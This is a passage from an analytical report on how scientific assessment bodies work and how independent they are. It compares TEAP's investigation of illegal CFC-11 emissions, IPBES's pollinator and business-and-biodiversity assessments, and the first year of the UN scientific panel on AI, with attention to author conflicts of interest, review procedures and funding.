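Emissions began to rise in about 2013 and the first paper appeared in 2018, so finding the problem took about five years, much longer than TEAP needed to investigate it. Montzka had discussed the uneven decline at two scientific conferences in 2016, when it was still unclear whether changes in the atmosphere could explain it.

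Part of this delay is hard to avoid. CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years, so one year's extra emissions barely change the total. Scientists need several years of data to separate those emissions from the effects of the winds. A smaller illegal industry might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The other part comes from where the stations are. Gosan and Hateruma can detect emissions from eastern mainland China, the Korean Peninsula and western Japan, but many populated regions have no station close enough for scientists to estimate their emissions. In 2021, NOAA still could not say where the rest of the extra CFC-11 had come from. It also could not rule out that some production continued, since emissions in 2019 were 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above what scientists would expect without illegal production.

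The delay added to the damage because factories kept putting CFC-11 into foam. Montzka and colleagues (2021) estimated that illegal producers made an average of 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, a wider range than TEAP's. By the start of 2020, this had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank of CFC-11 held in foam and other products. If illegal production stays low, the resulting increase in atmospheric chlorine should remain below 2.5%, but the foam will keep leaking for decades.

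## IPBES assessments of pollinators and of business

IPBES works more slowly than TEAP and relies mainly on published research. Two of its assessments directly concerned companies' interests. One, finished in 2016, covered the decline of bees and other pollinators, which many scientists blamed partly on pesticides. The other, finished in February 2026, covered how businesses affect nature and how they can measure those effects.

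### How IPBES makes an assessment

The procedures that IPBES adopted in January 2015 divide a standard assessment into these steps:

1. Governments, other treaty bodies and outside organisations suggest subjects. The bureau ranks them together with the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, a group of 25 scientists whom the plenary elects.
2. If the plenary agrees, a group of experts scopes the assessment, which means settling its questions, chapters, cost and timetable. The plenary usually decides afterwards whether to go ahead. If it has given permission in advance, governments get four weeks to comment on the scope.
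3. Governments and scientific organisations nominate authors, and the expert panel selects them.
4. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review for six to eight weeks.
5. The authors write a second draft and a first draft of the summary for policymakers. Governments and experts review both for at least eight weeks.
6. The authors finish the report, and governments send final comments at least two weeks before the plenary meets.
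7. The plenary accepts the chapters as a whole and approves the summary line by line. Both decisions require consensus.

No more than 20% of the authors may be the organisations' nominees, and governments' nominees fill the remaining places. The cap is based on who nominates an author, not who employs them, so a company's scientist counts as a government nominee if a government nominates her.

A fast-track assessment needs only a brief scoping by a small team. Governments and experts review one draft instead of two, commenting on the report and its summary together for as little as six weeks. The plenary still approves the summary line by line.

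Outside review takes up a fairly small part of the time. The two reviews in a standard assessment can take as little as 14 weeks, not counting the final government comments, while the whole process takes about four years, according to Bansard, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Summary of the Twelfth Session of the Plenary*. (Estimates of three years probably leave out the scoping.) Their history of the plenary's decisions also shows how long governments have waited for recent assessments:

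| Assessment | Track | Plenary approved the scope or the work | Plenary approved the summary | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity, water, food and health | Standard | June 2021 | December 2024 | 42 months |
| Transformative change | Standard | June 2021 | December 2024 | 42 months |
| Business and biodiversity | Fast | July 2022 | February 2026 | 43 months |
| Monitoring biodiversity | Fast | September 2023 | Due in the second half of 2027 | About 4 years |

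By this measure, the fast track has been no faster. Bansard and colleagues write that IPBES developed the business assessment in a little more than two years, which implies that work began more than a year after the plenary approved the scope. Carbon Brief's *IPBES* gives three years for the same work. Governments first raised the idea under the UN biodiversity treaty in 2018, so they waited more than seven years for the assessment.

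The timing of plenaries can also delay an assessment. The monitoring assessment is expected to be finished in 2026, but IPBES would have found it hard to organise two plenaries that year and will not hold the next one until the second half of 2027. The finished report may therefore wait a year or so for governments to meet.

IPBES has worked faster than this. It began the pollinator assessment in 2014 and finished it two years later. Bansard and colleagues call the business assessment the first fast-track assessment, but IISD (2013), which publishes their bulletin, reported that IPBES was already scoping one in November 2013.

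### Two company scientists among the pollinator authors

Two of the 62 experts IPBES named in 2014 for its pollinator assessment worked for the agrochemical companies Syngenta and Bayer. Both companies sold neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that many scientists suspected of killing bees. The European Union had restricted three of these chemicals in 2013.

The two scientists were lead authors, who draft assigned parts of a chapter. Coordinating lead authors oversee the chapters, and the co-chairs oversee the whole report. Neither co-chair worked for a pesticide company.

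Many scientists saw the appointments as a conflict of interest that endangered the credibility of both the report and IPBES. Hochkirch, McGowan and Van Der Sluijs (2014) argued in *Publishing*, a letter to *Nature*, that biodiversity reports needed rules for their authors.

One argument for including company scientists is that pesticide makers carry out much of the safety testing that regulators require, so their staff know how the tests work and where they fall short. TEAP relies on company engineers for a similar reason. But many of the experts on the early ozone panels worked for firms that used CFCs and needed to replace them, whereas Syngenta and Bayer wanted to keep selling the products under review.

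The head of the IPBES secretariat defended the organization in a letter published in *Nature* on January 15, 2015 (Larigauderie, *Pollinator assessment*, 2015). Governments meeting in Bonn that week adopted a conflict-of-interest policy (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *3rd Session of the IPBES Plenary*, 2015).

The dispute may have sped up the policy, but it did not create it. IPBES already had a draft, UNEP's *Draft conflict of interest policy and procedures* (December 2012), more than a year before it chose the pollinator authors. Governments had not yet adopted any rules when it chose them.

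IPBES also kept industry experts on the team. The assessment eventually involved 74 people from universities and industry, according to a case study for REF, Britain's official review of university research. They drew on more than 27,000 papers.

### Did their employment change the findings?

The plenary approved the pollinator summary in Kuala Lumpur in February 2016. Its conclusions on pesticides, in Potts, Imperatriz-Fonseca and colleagues (2016), in *Summary for policymakers of the assessment report*, were cautious but did not clear the products:

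- In controlled experiments, insecticides killed pollinators or harmed them in other ways.
- The few field studies with realistic doses disagreed, depending on the species and on how farmers used the pesticide.
- Nobody had resolved how harm to individual insects affects colonies and populations in the long run.
- Neonicotinoids harmed bees in some studies. One recent study had found that they reduced the survival and reproduction of wild pollinators in real fields, while the evidence on managed honeybee colonies conflicted.

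The potato growers' magazine Spudman (2016) carried the launch announcement, which listed reducing pesticide exposure among the ways to protect pollinators. A pesticide company would not have chosen to publish that, although the emphasis on unresolved questions may have suited one.

The best evidence of a problem concerns an early draft. Gérard Arnold, a French bee researcher, examined how it treated the toxic effects of pesticides on bees. He argued that an assessment has to examine each possible cause of bee deaths in a balanced way, and found that this section did not. IPBES partly corrected the section after independent experts reviewed it, according to *The first version of the IPBES report in question*, a notice from EGCE, a research laboratory near Paris.

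Arnold's finding shows that the draft was unbalanced, but it is harder to show why. One obvious possible reason is that an author worked for a pesticide maker. Authors might also have missed part of a very large literature, or relied too heavily on the kinds of study they knew best. To separate these explanations, it would help to know who drafted the disputed passages, which studies they left out, and whether the errors mostly favoured the companies.

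The caution in the final summary is even weaker evidence of company influence. Field studies conflicted in 2016, and a text that every government must accept tends to become more cautious whoever drafts it. It is reasonable to suspect that company employment affected the first draft, but there is no good evidence that it changed the final findings.

The case mainly shows the value of outside review. Two company scientists could not control a team of more than 60, but a few people can strongly influence a specialised section. The independent reviewers spotted the imbalance because they knew the field and could read the studies themselves. They could not have done this if the main evidence had been company data that only the authors had seen.

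Under the 2015 procedures, IPBES also publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is final, so readers can check how the text changed. TEAP's meetings are closed and leave no comparable record.

### IPBES checks authors in private, before they start

The 2015 policy uses nearly the same definition of a conflict as TEAP's rules, but IPBES applies it differently:

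| | TEAP | IPBES |
|---|---|---|
| When experts declare their interests | Every year, and when something changes | Before appointment, and when something changes |
| Who can read the declarations | Anyone, on the secretariat's website | The secretariat and the people who decide on conflicts |
| Who decides | Co-chairs, or the panel by a three-fourths majority | A committee of nine, with an appeal to the bureau |
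| If a conflict cannot be resolved | Colleagues can exclude the expert from part of the work | The expert cannot help prepare the report |
| If a business secret prevents disclosure | The expert must leave related discussions | No special rule |

Three members of the IPBES committee come from the bureau. The bureau chooses five more from government nominees, one from each UN region. The ninth member is a legal expert from the organisation that hosts the secretariat. The committee normally decides by consensus.

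This arrangement has a clear advantage over TEAP's, because experts do not have to vote on a colleague they will go on working with, and the committee can deal with a conflict of interest before the expert has written anything. But the committee's members are still close to governments, so they may find it awkward to reject a government's nominee.

The secrecy of the forms is harder to defend. IPBES keeps them confidential and destroys them five years after the author's role ends, so outsiders cannot check them for a missing shareholding, as a competitor or campaigner could with TEAP's. The committee reports to the plenary on its activities, but a summary of its work cannot replace the declarations.

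Confidentiality may make IPBES authors more candid, because they can tell the committee about a private consultancy without telling competitors. That is probably also why IPBES has no rule on business secrets. TEAP publishes its forms, so it had to decide what to do about members who could not fill them in completely. But confidentiality also means that an IPBES author's colleagues may never learn about her client, so they would not know to read her drafts with extra care.

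Authors also have some discretion over what they declare on the form. IPBES asks only for interests that are "significant and relevant", and tells authors to declare an interest when in doubt. Jobs, consultancies, investments, patents, research funding and a close relative's financial interests can all qualify.

The policy would not automatically have excluded the Syngenta and Bayer scientists, because it does not ban company employees and the committee must try to resolve a conflict before rejecting anyone. The committee could have let them work on the assessment but recused them from everything on pesticides. That would have removed the most obvious conflict, but also much of the reason for including them.

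Like TEAP, IPBES treats strong opinions, which it calls "bias", separately from conflicts of interest. It expects the people who choose authors to balance those opinions. It also tells authors to avoid approving a text on a government's behalf if they helped write it.

### Most companies do not report their effects on nature

The business assessment had a different problem with evidence. Of the companies that publish reports, fewer than 1% mention their effects on biodiversity, according to IPBES's *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* (2026). The share is growing as new reporting standards come in, but most companies still have few incentives to measure or disclose these effects.

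Much of the missing information may not exist. Working out how a chocolate maker affects forests requires knowing where and how its cocoa was grown. Traders may buy and sell the cocoa several times before it reaches the factory, and often nobody keeps a record of the farm. IPBES found that companies do not commonly collect or report the location of their activities together with how they manage the land.

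American methyl bromide suppliers knew how much gas they held, and a government agency had added up the figures, so publication alone could fill the gap. But if a company has never traced where its cocoa comes from, someone has to pay to collect that data before it can be published. A disclosure rule helps only if it makes the company collect the data.

Regulation seems to increase biodiversity assessment and reporting. Mining companies, which often need permits for particular sites, carry out more biodiversity assessments than firms in other sectors. Financial institutions also report more often than others, probably because they face disclosure rules or expect them soon. But in a survey of financial institutions, access to reliable data was among the three most commonly cited obstacles to assessing risks from nature.

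IPBES had no power to demand records from companies. It therefore assessed the methods for measuring a company's effects on nature, and how much the company depends on nature, rather than trying to measure those effects itself. It judged each method by three tests:

- Coverage: does the method include all the relevant places and effects?
- Accuracy: do the results correctly describe what the method is supposed to measure?
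- Responsiveness: can the method link a change in nature to something the company did?

A model based on industry averages can cover a bank's whole portfolio, but finding out whether one mine's restoration project worked requires observing the site. IPBES also warned that models can look more precise than their data allow. A rough method may still be good enough to choose between two raw materials if it correctly identifies the less harmful one.

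IPBES could do this useful work without private data. Governments could use it to ask companies better questions, but not to identify which companies were doing the most damage. IPBES found that existing methods had not produced comparable estimates for all sectors and businesses.

IPBES's rules on sources would have made confidential data difficult to use in any case. Authors should rely mainly on public, peer-reviewed research. They may use an unpublished industry report if they justify it, label it as unpublished and provide a copy, which reviewers can ask to see. They cannot use scientific results that someone has only told them about. A TEAP committee, by contrast, can take into account an engineer member's spoken explanation of why a process failed, without needing a document.

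Readers can therefore check an IPBES report much more easily, but companies have little reason to give IPBES anything they would not publish. The assessment instead recommended that companies share more of their data and that governments promote or require disclosure.

### Authors from finance and consulting

The assessment had 79 authors and other experts, some of them from the private sector. IPBES (2026) lists Robeco Switzerland, part of an asset management group, among the authors' affiliations in its official record of the summary. One of the 12 coordinating lead authors was a director at The Biodiversity Consultancy, a consulting firm, according to the firm's article *The IPBES Assessment* (2026).

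These authors had relevant experience, since investors have to use the methods that IPBES was assessing and consultants help companies apply them. They may also have had an interest in the result, because a firm that advises companies on biodiversity can expect more work if governments require more measurement.

This case differs from the pollinator case. Many people with nothing to sell also support the recommendation to measure more, and no evidence suggests that either employer influenced it. But readers should be able to weigh the employers' interest for themselves, and the summary makes this harder by listing authors by country and omitting the employer for most of them. Readers have to find the affiliations elsewhere and cannot see the conflict-of-interest forms at all.

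### Five days of negotiation in Manchester

Outside reviewers sent more than 6,000 comments on drafts of the business assessment. Governments then went through the summary in Manchester from Tuesday to Saturday, February 3–7, 2026. By Wednesday, progress was so slow that the chairs added an evening session, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 February 2026* (2026). On Saturday, delegates did not finish reading through the background messages until late afternoon, and they worked on the tables and figures into the night (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *IPBES 12 Highlights* (2026)). They stopped at 11:59 p.m., and the plenary approved the text the next morning without further comment.

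According to the summary, an estimated $7.3 trillion went to activities that directly harmed nature in 2023, about $4.9 trillion of it private finance and $2.4 trillion public subsidies. Only about $220 billion went to activities that help conserve nature or use it sustainably. In one of the disputes, some governments wanted the summary to show how much of the $7.3 trillion went to particular sectors, and others strongly opposed this.

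The approved summary contains the totals but no figures by sector. It notes "considerable differences between business sectors", and a footnote refers readers to the full report and to a UNEP report on finance for nature. An official who reads only the summary will learn that governments and investors spend trillions on harmful activities, but not which industries receive the most.

The sector figures survived in the full report because governments do not negotiate the chapters line by line. After governments accept a chapter, its authors can make only small editorial changes and changes needed to match the summary. Governments can therefore make a finding much less prominent, but they cannot easily remove it. Authors attend the negotiations to make sure that changes to the summary are consistent with the evidence.

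Other compromises were more cosmetic. Governments disagreed about the term "citizen science", and the text now refers to "citizen-based approaches, in some countries recognized as citizen science". Passages on the consent of Indigenous Peoples say it applies "in accordance with national legislation". One sentence in the version dated February 8 still has a stray square bracket, which negotiators use to mark disputed wording.

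Governments weakened the text, but at their repeated request it also mentions alternatives to conventional economic growth, including degrowth. It states plainly that businesses often lobby to keep policies that harm nature. The French policy institute IDDRI had criticised IPBES's early work for saying too little about the social, economic and political choices behind the loss of nature, a complaint that would be harder to make about this summary.

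### What approval gains, and what it costs in time

The main benefit is that more than 150 governments have accepted the same account of the evidence. The delegate from the Democratic Republic of the Congo called the summary "almost perfect". A minister who dislikes the $7.3 trillion figure cannot easily dismiss it as activists' opinion, because the ministry's own delegates could have objected in Manchester. Delegates also learn the contents of a report while they argue over it, and some will have to explain it at home.

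Governments may not use a report even after it is accepted. Bansard and colleagues write that delegates in Manchester were aware of this challenge, and the Latin American and Caribbean countries called it one of the platform's greatest. They asked for shorter summaries in simpler language. The business summary has ten key messages and 29 background messages, and negotiation tends to add qualifications.

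IPBES plans to count new policies that cite its assessments. This would help show whether governments use the assessments they approve, but not whether approval makes them use an assessment more. Testing that would require a comparison with similar reports that governments had not negotiated, which would be difficult because the two kinds of report also tend to cover different subjects.

The five days in Manchester were a small part of the 43 months that governments waited. Having to hold a plenary can cause a much longer delay, as with the monitoring assessment. A plenary also favours large delegations, which can follow several meetings at once. The Congolese delegate complained that some negotiating sessions took place only in English, and that the full summary was not yet available in the other UN languages when governments approved it.

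IPBES can already publish one kind of document, the technical paper, without the plenary approving the text. Its authors send it out for two rounds of review, the first lasting at least six weeks and the second at least four, and then finish it in consultation with the expert panel. If governments disagree with part of the paper, the authors can record the disagreement in a footnote. But a technical paper may use only material from assessments that the plenary has already accepted, so it cannot cover new evidence.

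In Manchester, governments discussed technical papers and more fast-track assessments as options for future work. Some delegates thought the fast track made IPBES more responsive. Others worried that it strained authors and left governments too little time to comment. The plenary then gave governments an additional review of the next two fast-track assessments, which will use some of the time the fast track is supposed to save.

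### The United States decided to leave

The United States helped found IPBES, but by the time the Manchester plenary opened it had announced that it would withdraw, even though membership had let it object to any line in a summary. Line-by-line approval can make it harder for a government to reject a particular finding, but it does little to stop one from abandoning the institution altogether.

American scientists remained involved in the business assessment. One of its three co-chairs and two of its 12 coordinating lead authors were US citizens. Bansard and colleagues write that it is not yet clear how the withdrawal will affect IPBES's scientific expertise.

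The financial effect was more immediate. IPBES chair David Obura acknowledged that the withdrawal had left a funding gap and said the platform needed to raise another $2.5 million a year. France, Japan and Britain together announced contributions worth about half of that, but Britain's pledge of £500,000 for 2026 was well below the £1.3 million it had given in 2025. The plenary put off choosing any new assessments until 2027, partly because of the budget.

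Other governments did not leave IPBES when the United States did. IPBES welcomed six new members in Manchester, including Poland and Slovenia, and all 27 European Union countries are now members.

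## The UN scientific panel on AI in its first year

Governments do not approve anything the UN AI panel writes, whereas they negotiate every line of an IPBES summary. The panel's 40 members publish what they can agree on. They released a preliminary report quickly, about four and a half months after the UN General Assembly appointed them. But the panel started with far fewer written rules than TEAP or IPBES now have, and critics soon asked how outsiders could tell whether it was independent.

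### What the General Assembly asked for

Governments promised a scientific panel on AI in September 2024, as part of a wider agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The details are in resolution 79/325 of August 26, 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It is only four pages long, and much of it concerns the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly conference at which the panel presents its report. It says this about the panel's work:

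- The members serve in a personal capacity for three years.
- They write one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing it.
- They may add thematic briefs when they see a need.
- They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country.
- The co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

The resolution describes the panel's work as "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The mandate does not include testing models or collecting new data. IPBES worked within a similar limit in its business assessment. AI developers publish more about their models than most companies do about their effects on nature, but a panel that only synthesises research depends on what developers and outside researchers choose to study and release.

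The resolution also restricts the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to non-military AI. The third draft added this explicitly, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel has taken this to exclude autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology. The line is hard to draw because the same ability often has both military and non-military uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal gang or an army, but the panel may write only about the criminal use.

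### 2,600 applicants for 40 places

Anyone could apply to join the panel between September 25 and October 31, 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, or about 65 for every place. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 candidates to the General Assembly (Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*).

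Governments had less say in choosing the AI panel's members than they do at the older bodies. They nominate all of TEAP's members and at least 80% of IPBES's authors, whereas the resolution only required the Secretary-General to give their nominations "due consideration". This makes it harder for a government to fill the panel with friendly experts, but it gives UN officials considerable influence over who is chosen.

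The resolution barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The 40 members have 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. The rule does not limit how many members work in the same country, and six members from other countries hold posts at American universities, including an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon and a Senegalese and a Latvian at Princeton.

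The limit on affiliations prevents any one company from dominating the panel, but not the industry as a whole. In theory, 20 companies with two employees each could have filled every seat.

### The United States voted against the appointments

The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025, but the United States asked for a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the members on February 12, 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

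The American delegate invoked sovereignty and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

The panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection misdescribes its powers. It makes more sense as a worry that an assessment most governments trust could later become the basis for rules. The Assembly had paired the panel with a forum on governance, which gives that worry some support.

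American opposition matters more for AI than for most subjects because American companies develop so many of the leading models. The panel cannot expect the US government to press those companies for unpublished information. Two US citizens still sit on the panel despite the vote.

Ukraine abstained because of Andrei Neznamov, a Russian nominee who is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank that also develops AI models. Ukraine's delegate said that "based on available information" this raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest. The resolution required candidates to disclose any conflicts of interest when they were nominated, but the delegate did not cite any disclosure. Ukraine could not vote against Neznamov alone because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together.

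Britain supported the appointments but urged the new members to decide how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

### Members who work for technology companies

Oweke counted four members with primary posts at large American technology companies. The table below, based on the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page, lists them and two others who have senior roles at companies elsewhere.

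| Member | Company | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads its AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Research director |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist, and a professor at Stanford |
| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank | Managing director for "human-centric AI" |
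| Román Orús | Multiverse Computing | Co-founder |

This is a small share compared with TEAP's refrigeration committee, where more than a third of members work for manufacturers. Also, nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic, which are both important developers.

Other members have business ties that are easier to overlook. Tuka Alhanai, who leads research at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus, is a founding partner of an AI services firm. Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski, both academics, have co-founded companies. Jian Wang, who now directs a Chinese research laboratory, founded Alibaba's cloud business. It is unclear from his short biography whether he still has a financial interest in Alibaba. A TEAP member in his position would have to publicly declare any shares.

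TEAP includes company engineers because they know the products best, but this reason is weaker for the AI panel. Nickel researches alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and the governance of frontier AI, so he may well know how a developer tests its models. Barral's biography emphasises healthcare, and Tadesse's emphasises work with governments and charities. Both are qualified to assess AI's uses in those areas, but are not obvious sources on how a model behaves in a company's internal safety tests.

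Even a member who does know about such tests may not be free to talk about them. Oweke notes that employees of some of these companies have accused them of suppressing unfavourable research. The resolution neither asks members to share what they know from their jobs nor offers them any protection if they do.

### A report written in about six weeks

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | The Assembly establishes the panel |
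| February 12, 2026 | The Assembly appoints the members |
| March 3 | The panel first meets and elects its co-chairs |
| April | Members meet in Madrid for three days |
| July 1 | The panel publishes its preliminary report |
| July 6–7 | Governments discuss AI at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva |
| 2027 | The first full annual report is due |

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. On June 19, they briefed governments on the panel's work (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

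The panel split into seven working groups, on subjects ranging from the science of AI to child safety. Members ranked the groups and chose where they could contribute most, and everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. The whole panel met online every week. In Madrid, members set up a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. The panel did the rest of its work in more than 60 virtual meetings.

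According to a United Nations transcript, Ressa told reporters at the launch that writing the report took about a month and a half. Its figures ran only through May, which she said already felt "like a while ago".

Governments received the AI panel's report ten months after the resolution. TEAP also took ten months to deliver its final report on CFC-11 after the Parties asked for it. The AI panel could be quicker next time, because more than half of its ten months went on choosing members, whose terms run until February 2029. But TEAP had to answer a specific question by finding evidence that would separate one explanation from another, while the AI panel wrote a broad survey of a field in which many of its members already worked.

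The panel's speed limited how well it could check the report. Its account of how it made the report mentions no review of the drafts by outside experts. IPBES's two outside reviews take at least 14 weeks, about twice as long as the panel spent writing. Outside reviewers caught the imbalance in the pollinator draft. The AI panel's members could check one another's work, but a group of 40 covering subjects from biology to labour markets will include only a few specialists in each.

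Bengio told governments that the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts. The panel has much more time for this before its 2027 report, which the UN Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes as its first comprehensive one, than when it writes a thematic brief on a recent event.

The members adopted the preliminary report by "broad consensus", which meant that nobody had to endorse every point. Ressa said that scientists from different countries agreed surprisingly easily, but that writing by consensus pulled the text towards the centre, so governments should take it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

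This is plausible for findings that members wanted to state more strongly. But consensus also restrains members who think a risk is exaggerated, so the text may omit reassuring judgements as well as alarming ones. Readers would need to know what the members disagreed about to tell whether the text understates or overstates a particular risk.

### No power over company data, and no approval by governments

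The resolution gives the panel no power to demand anything from a company. The panel may consult outside experts informally, and a developer could describe unpublished results in such a conversation. But the resolution has no rules for handling confidential business information, so a company that wanted to help would first have to ask who would see its data and what the panel could publish. When a journalist at the launch asked whether technology companies were willing to work with the panel, or even listen to it, neither co-chair named one that was.

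This gap is serious, especially when the panel assesses the newest models, because the panel itself has reported how much the evidence on AI safety depends on developers.

Governments cannot change the panel's text. Its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI. Oweke, who took part in the negotiations, writes that developing countries wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel and more influence over nominations. Developed countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides agreed much more readily on keeping the panel independent of technology companies.

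The AI panel can therefore publish as soon as its members are satisfied, without negotiations like those over the IPBES business summary. But no government has accepted what it wrote, and the American government objected to the panel before it wrote anything.

Governments also keep some indirect influence. The Assembly appoints the members and may reconsider the panel's terms in 2027, and three governments help fund it. Bengio and Ressa say that making no policy recommendations helps protect the panel. Bengio told reporters that such recommendations would make its work "very politicized". TEAP works under a similar rule.

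### The International AI Safety Report got there first

The UN panel follows an earlier international assessment of AI risk, the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit in Britain in November 2023. Bengio also chairs that report. The report focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also covers opportunities and AI's wider effects on society.

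The Safety Report sends its drafts to reviewers who include staff of AI companies. These reviewers can correct mistakes and point out results the writers have missed, which gives the report some of the benefit of company expertise, but the writers decide what to do with the comments. This does not solve the problem of access to company information, because reviewers can leave out whatever their company wants to keep private.

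The Safety Report also had written procedures from early on. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) says the report should explain where and why experts disagree, and can note dissenting views when the experts do not reach consensus. Britain asked the UN panel for similar procedures two years later.

Because even a yearly report proved too slow, the Safety Report issued two short updates, in October and November 2025, between its full reports of January 2025 and February 2026. The UN panel can use its thematic briefs for the same purpose.

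The preliminary report cites the Safety Report, including on recent progress in AI, and the two reports share a chair. Governments should therefore not treat them as two independent assessments when they agree.

### Members disclose conflicts, but nobody has said what happens next

The resolution requires candidates to make "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality. Members must keep these disclosures up to date. Earlier drafts worded this less strongly, according to Digital Watch.

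That is a reasonable starting point, but most of what makes disclosure useful is missing. The resolution does not say:

- who reads the disclosures
- whether the public can see them
- how serious an interest must be before it becomes a problem
- whether a member with a conflict may still draft, discuss or approve the text on that subject

TEAP has addressed these questions by publishing declarations, and IPBES has done so through a committee. The AI panel has not published similar declarations and does not appear to have a similar committee.

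Without a recusal rule, an employee of Meta could help write a passage on the risks of publishing a model's weights, which Meta has done with several of its models. Members chose their own working groups, so the company employees could also have joined the same one. An Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposal for the panel had suggested allowing at most three experts with industry ties in each working group and putting companies on a separate advisory council, but the resolution includes neither measure.

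Oweke attributes the gaps to the negotiations. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text and left the members to work out their own procedures.

General UN rules provide a further safeguard. The members are UN "experts on mission", subject to rules of conduct, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. That promise would bar Barral from taking instructions from Google on what to write, but, as at TEAP, an employer can have influence without giving instructions.

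### Who pays for the panel

The resolution provides for UN staff to support the panel "within existing resources" and encourages governments, companies and foundations to give money, with these contributions to be public. The preliminary report thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. It does not say how much each gave, or whether the donations were money or help in kind.

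A reader cannot tell whether the panel depends heavily on any one donor. Spain is a donor that also co-led the negotiations on the resolution with Costa Rica and offered to host the first in-person meeting. This is normal diplomacy and not evidence of undue influence, but it would still be useful to know the size of Spain's contribution.

The panel also needs more money. Bengio called further in-person meetings vital and asked governments to pay for them. The resolution does not prevent a frontier developer from offering to pay for them instead. Companies help fund TEAP's work, but its members must declare who funds them.

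Nine officials from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the UN human rights office served as rapporteurs for the report, and three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit it. To protect the panel's independence, the drafting staff answered to the panel on content and to their university only on administrative matters. The head of the UN's digital office coordinates the whole secretariat, although Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to give that office the job and had wanted to involve more UN bodies.

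### Critics asked for proof of independence

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel was asking the public to trust it without showing how it dealt with donors' influence or members' interests. They said they had no evidence that anyone had captured the panel and did not doubt its members' integrity.

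This is the critics' strongest point, and the panel could address much of it with little extra work because members already have to disclose their interests. The critics pointed out that the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews them in confidence. They preferred that the AI panel publish its members' declarations, and they also wanted a conflict-of-interest committee and rules on recusal. The incomplete forms at TEAP suggest that publication alone would not be enough.

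They also complained that the panel had played down its disagreements. The preliminary report says the panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists, but its disclaimer says only that members need not endorse every point. TEAP's halon committee did better in 1989 by publishing its members' differing views. The AI panel could do the same on questions that widely divide experts, such as how likely AI agents are to escape human control.

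The critics also objected that the panel warned about developers assessing their own models, but then relied on figures from developers or people close to them. Their example was the estimate of how fast the tasks AI agents can complete are getting longer. This is not the best example, since the leading work on that question comes from METR, which does not develop models. But their general point is right. When a panel's only available figure comes from a developer, it should tell readers where the figure came from and whether anyone has checked it.

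The critics were less convincing about the panel's priorities. They argued that the report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, in line with the research interests of some prominent members, and gave less attention to harm from existing systems. Yet most of the seven working groups covered subjects like health, employment, human rights and children, and the panel's planned briefs include the environment and child safety. Bengio said the whole panel had chosen the seven themes for their relevance to policy. He did not explain how the panel decided which findings to emphasise, so the request for a published method still makes sense.

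Tucker and colleagues also proposed that the panel publish summaries of its meetings. The summaries would help outsiders see who had argued for what, but they could make members more guarded, especially those who might criticise their government or employer. The IPBES practice of publishing drafts and review comments afterwards may suit the panel better, because it keeps discussions among authors private.

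Their last proposal was to pool donations, so that no government pays for a particular report, and to separate the panel's scientific work from the UN's digital office, which promotes its own policies. The panel cannot make these changes alone, because governments and the UN control its money and secretariat.

Dignum, one of the critics, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, as the article disclosed. That gives her inside knowledge, and perhaps a stake in how the panel turns out.

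### How the panel and the UN have answered

Neither the panel nor the UN seems to have replied to the article directly, but the FAQ had already set out their general position. It says that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial, and that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work. The critics had also asked whether governments could filter the panel's text. The FAQ answers much of that question by stating that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

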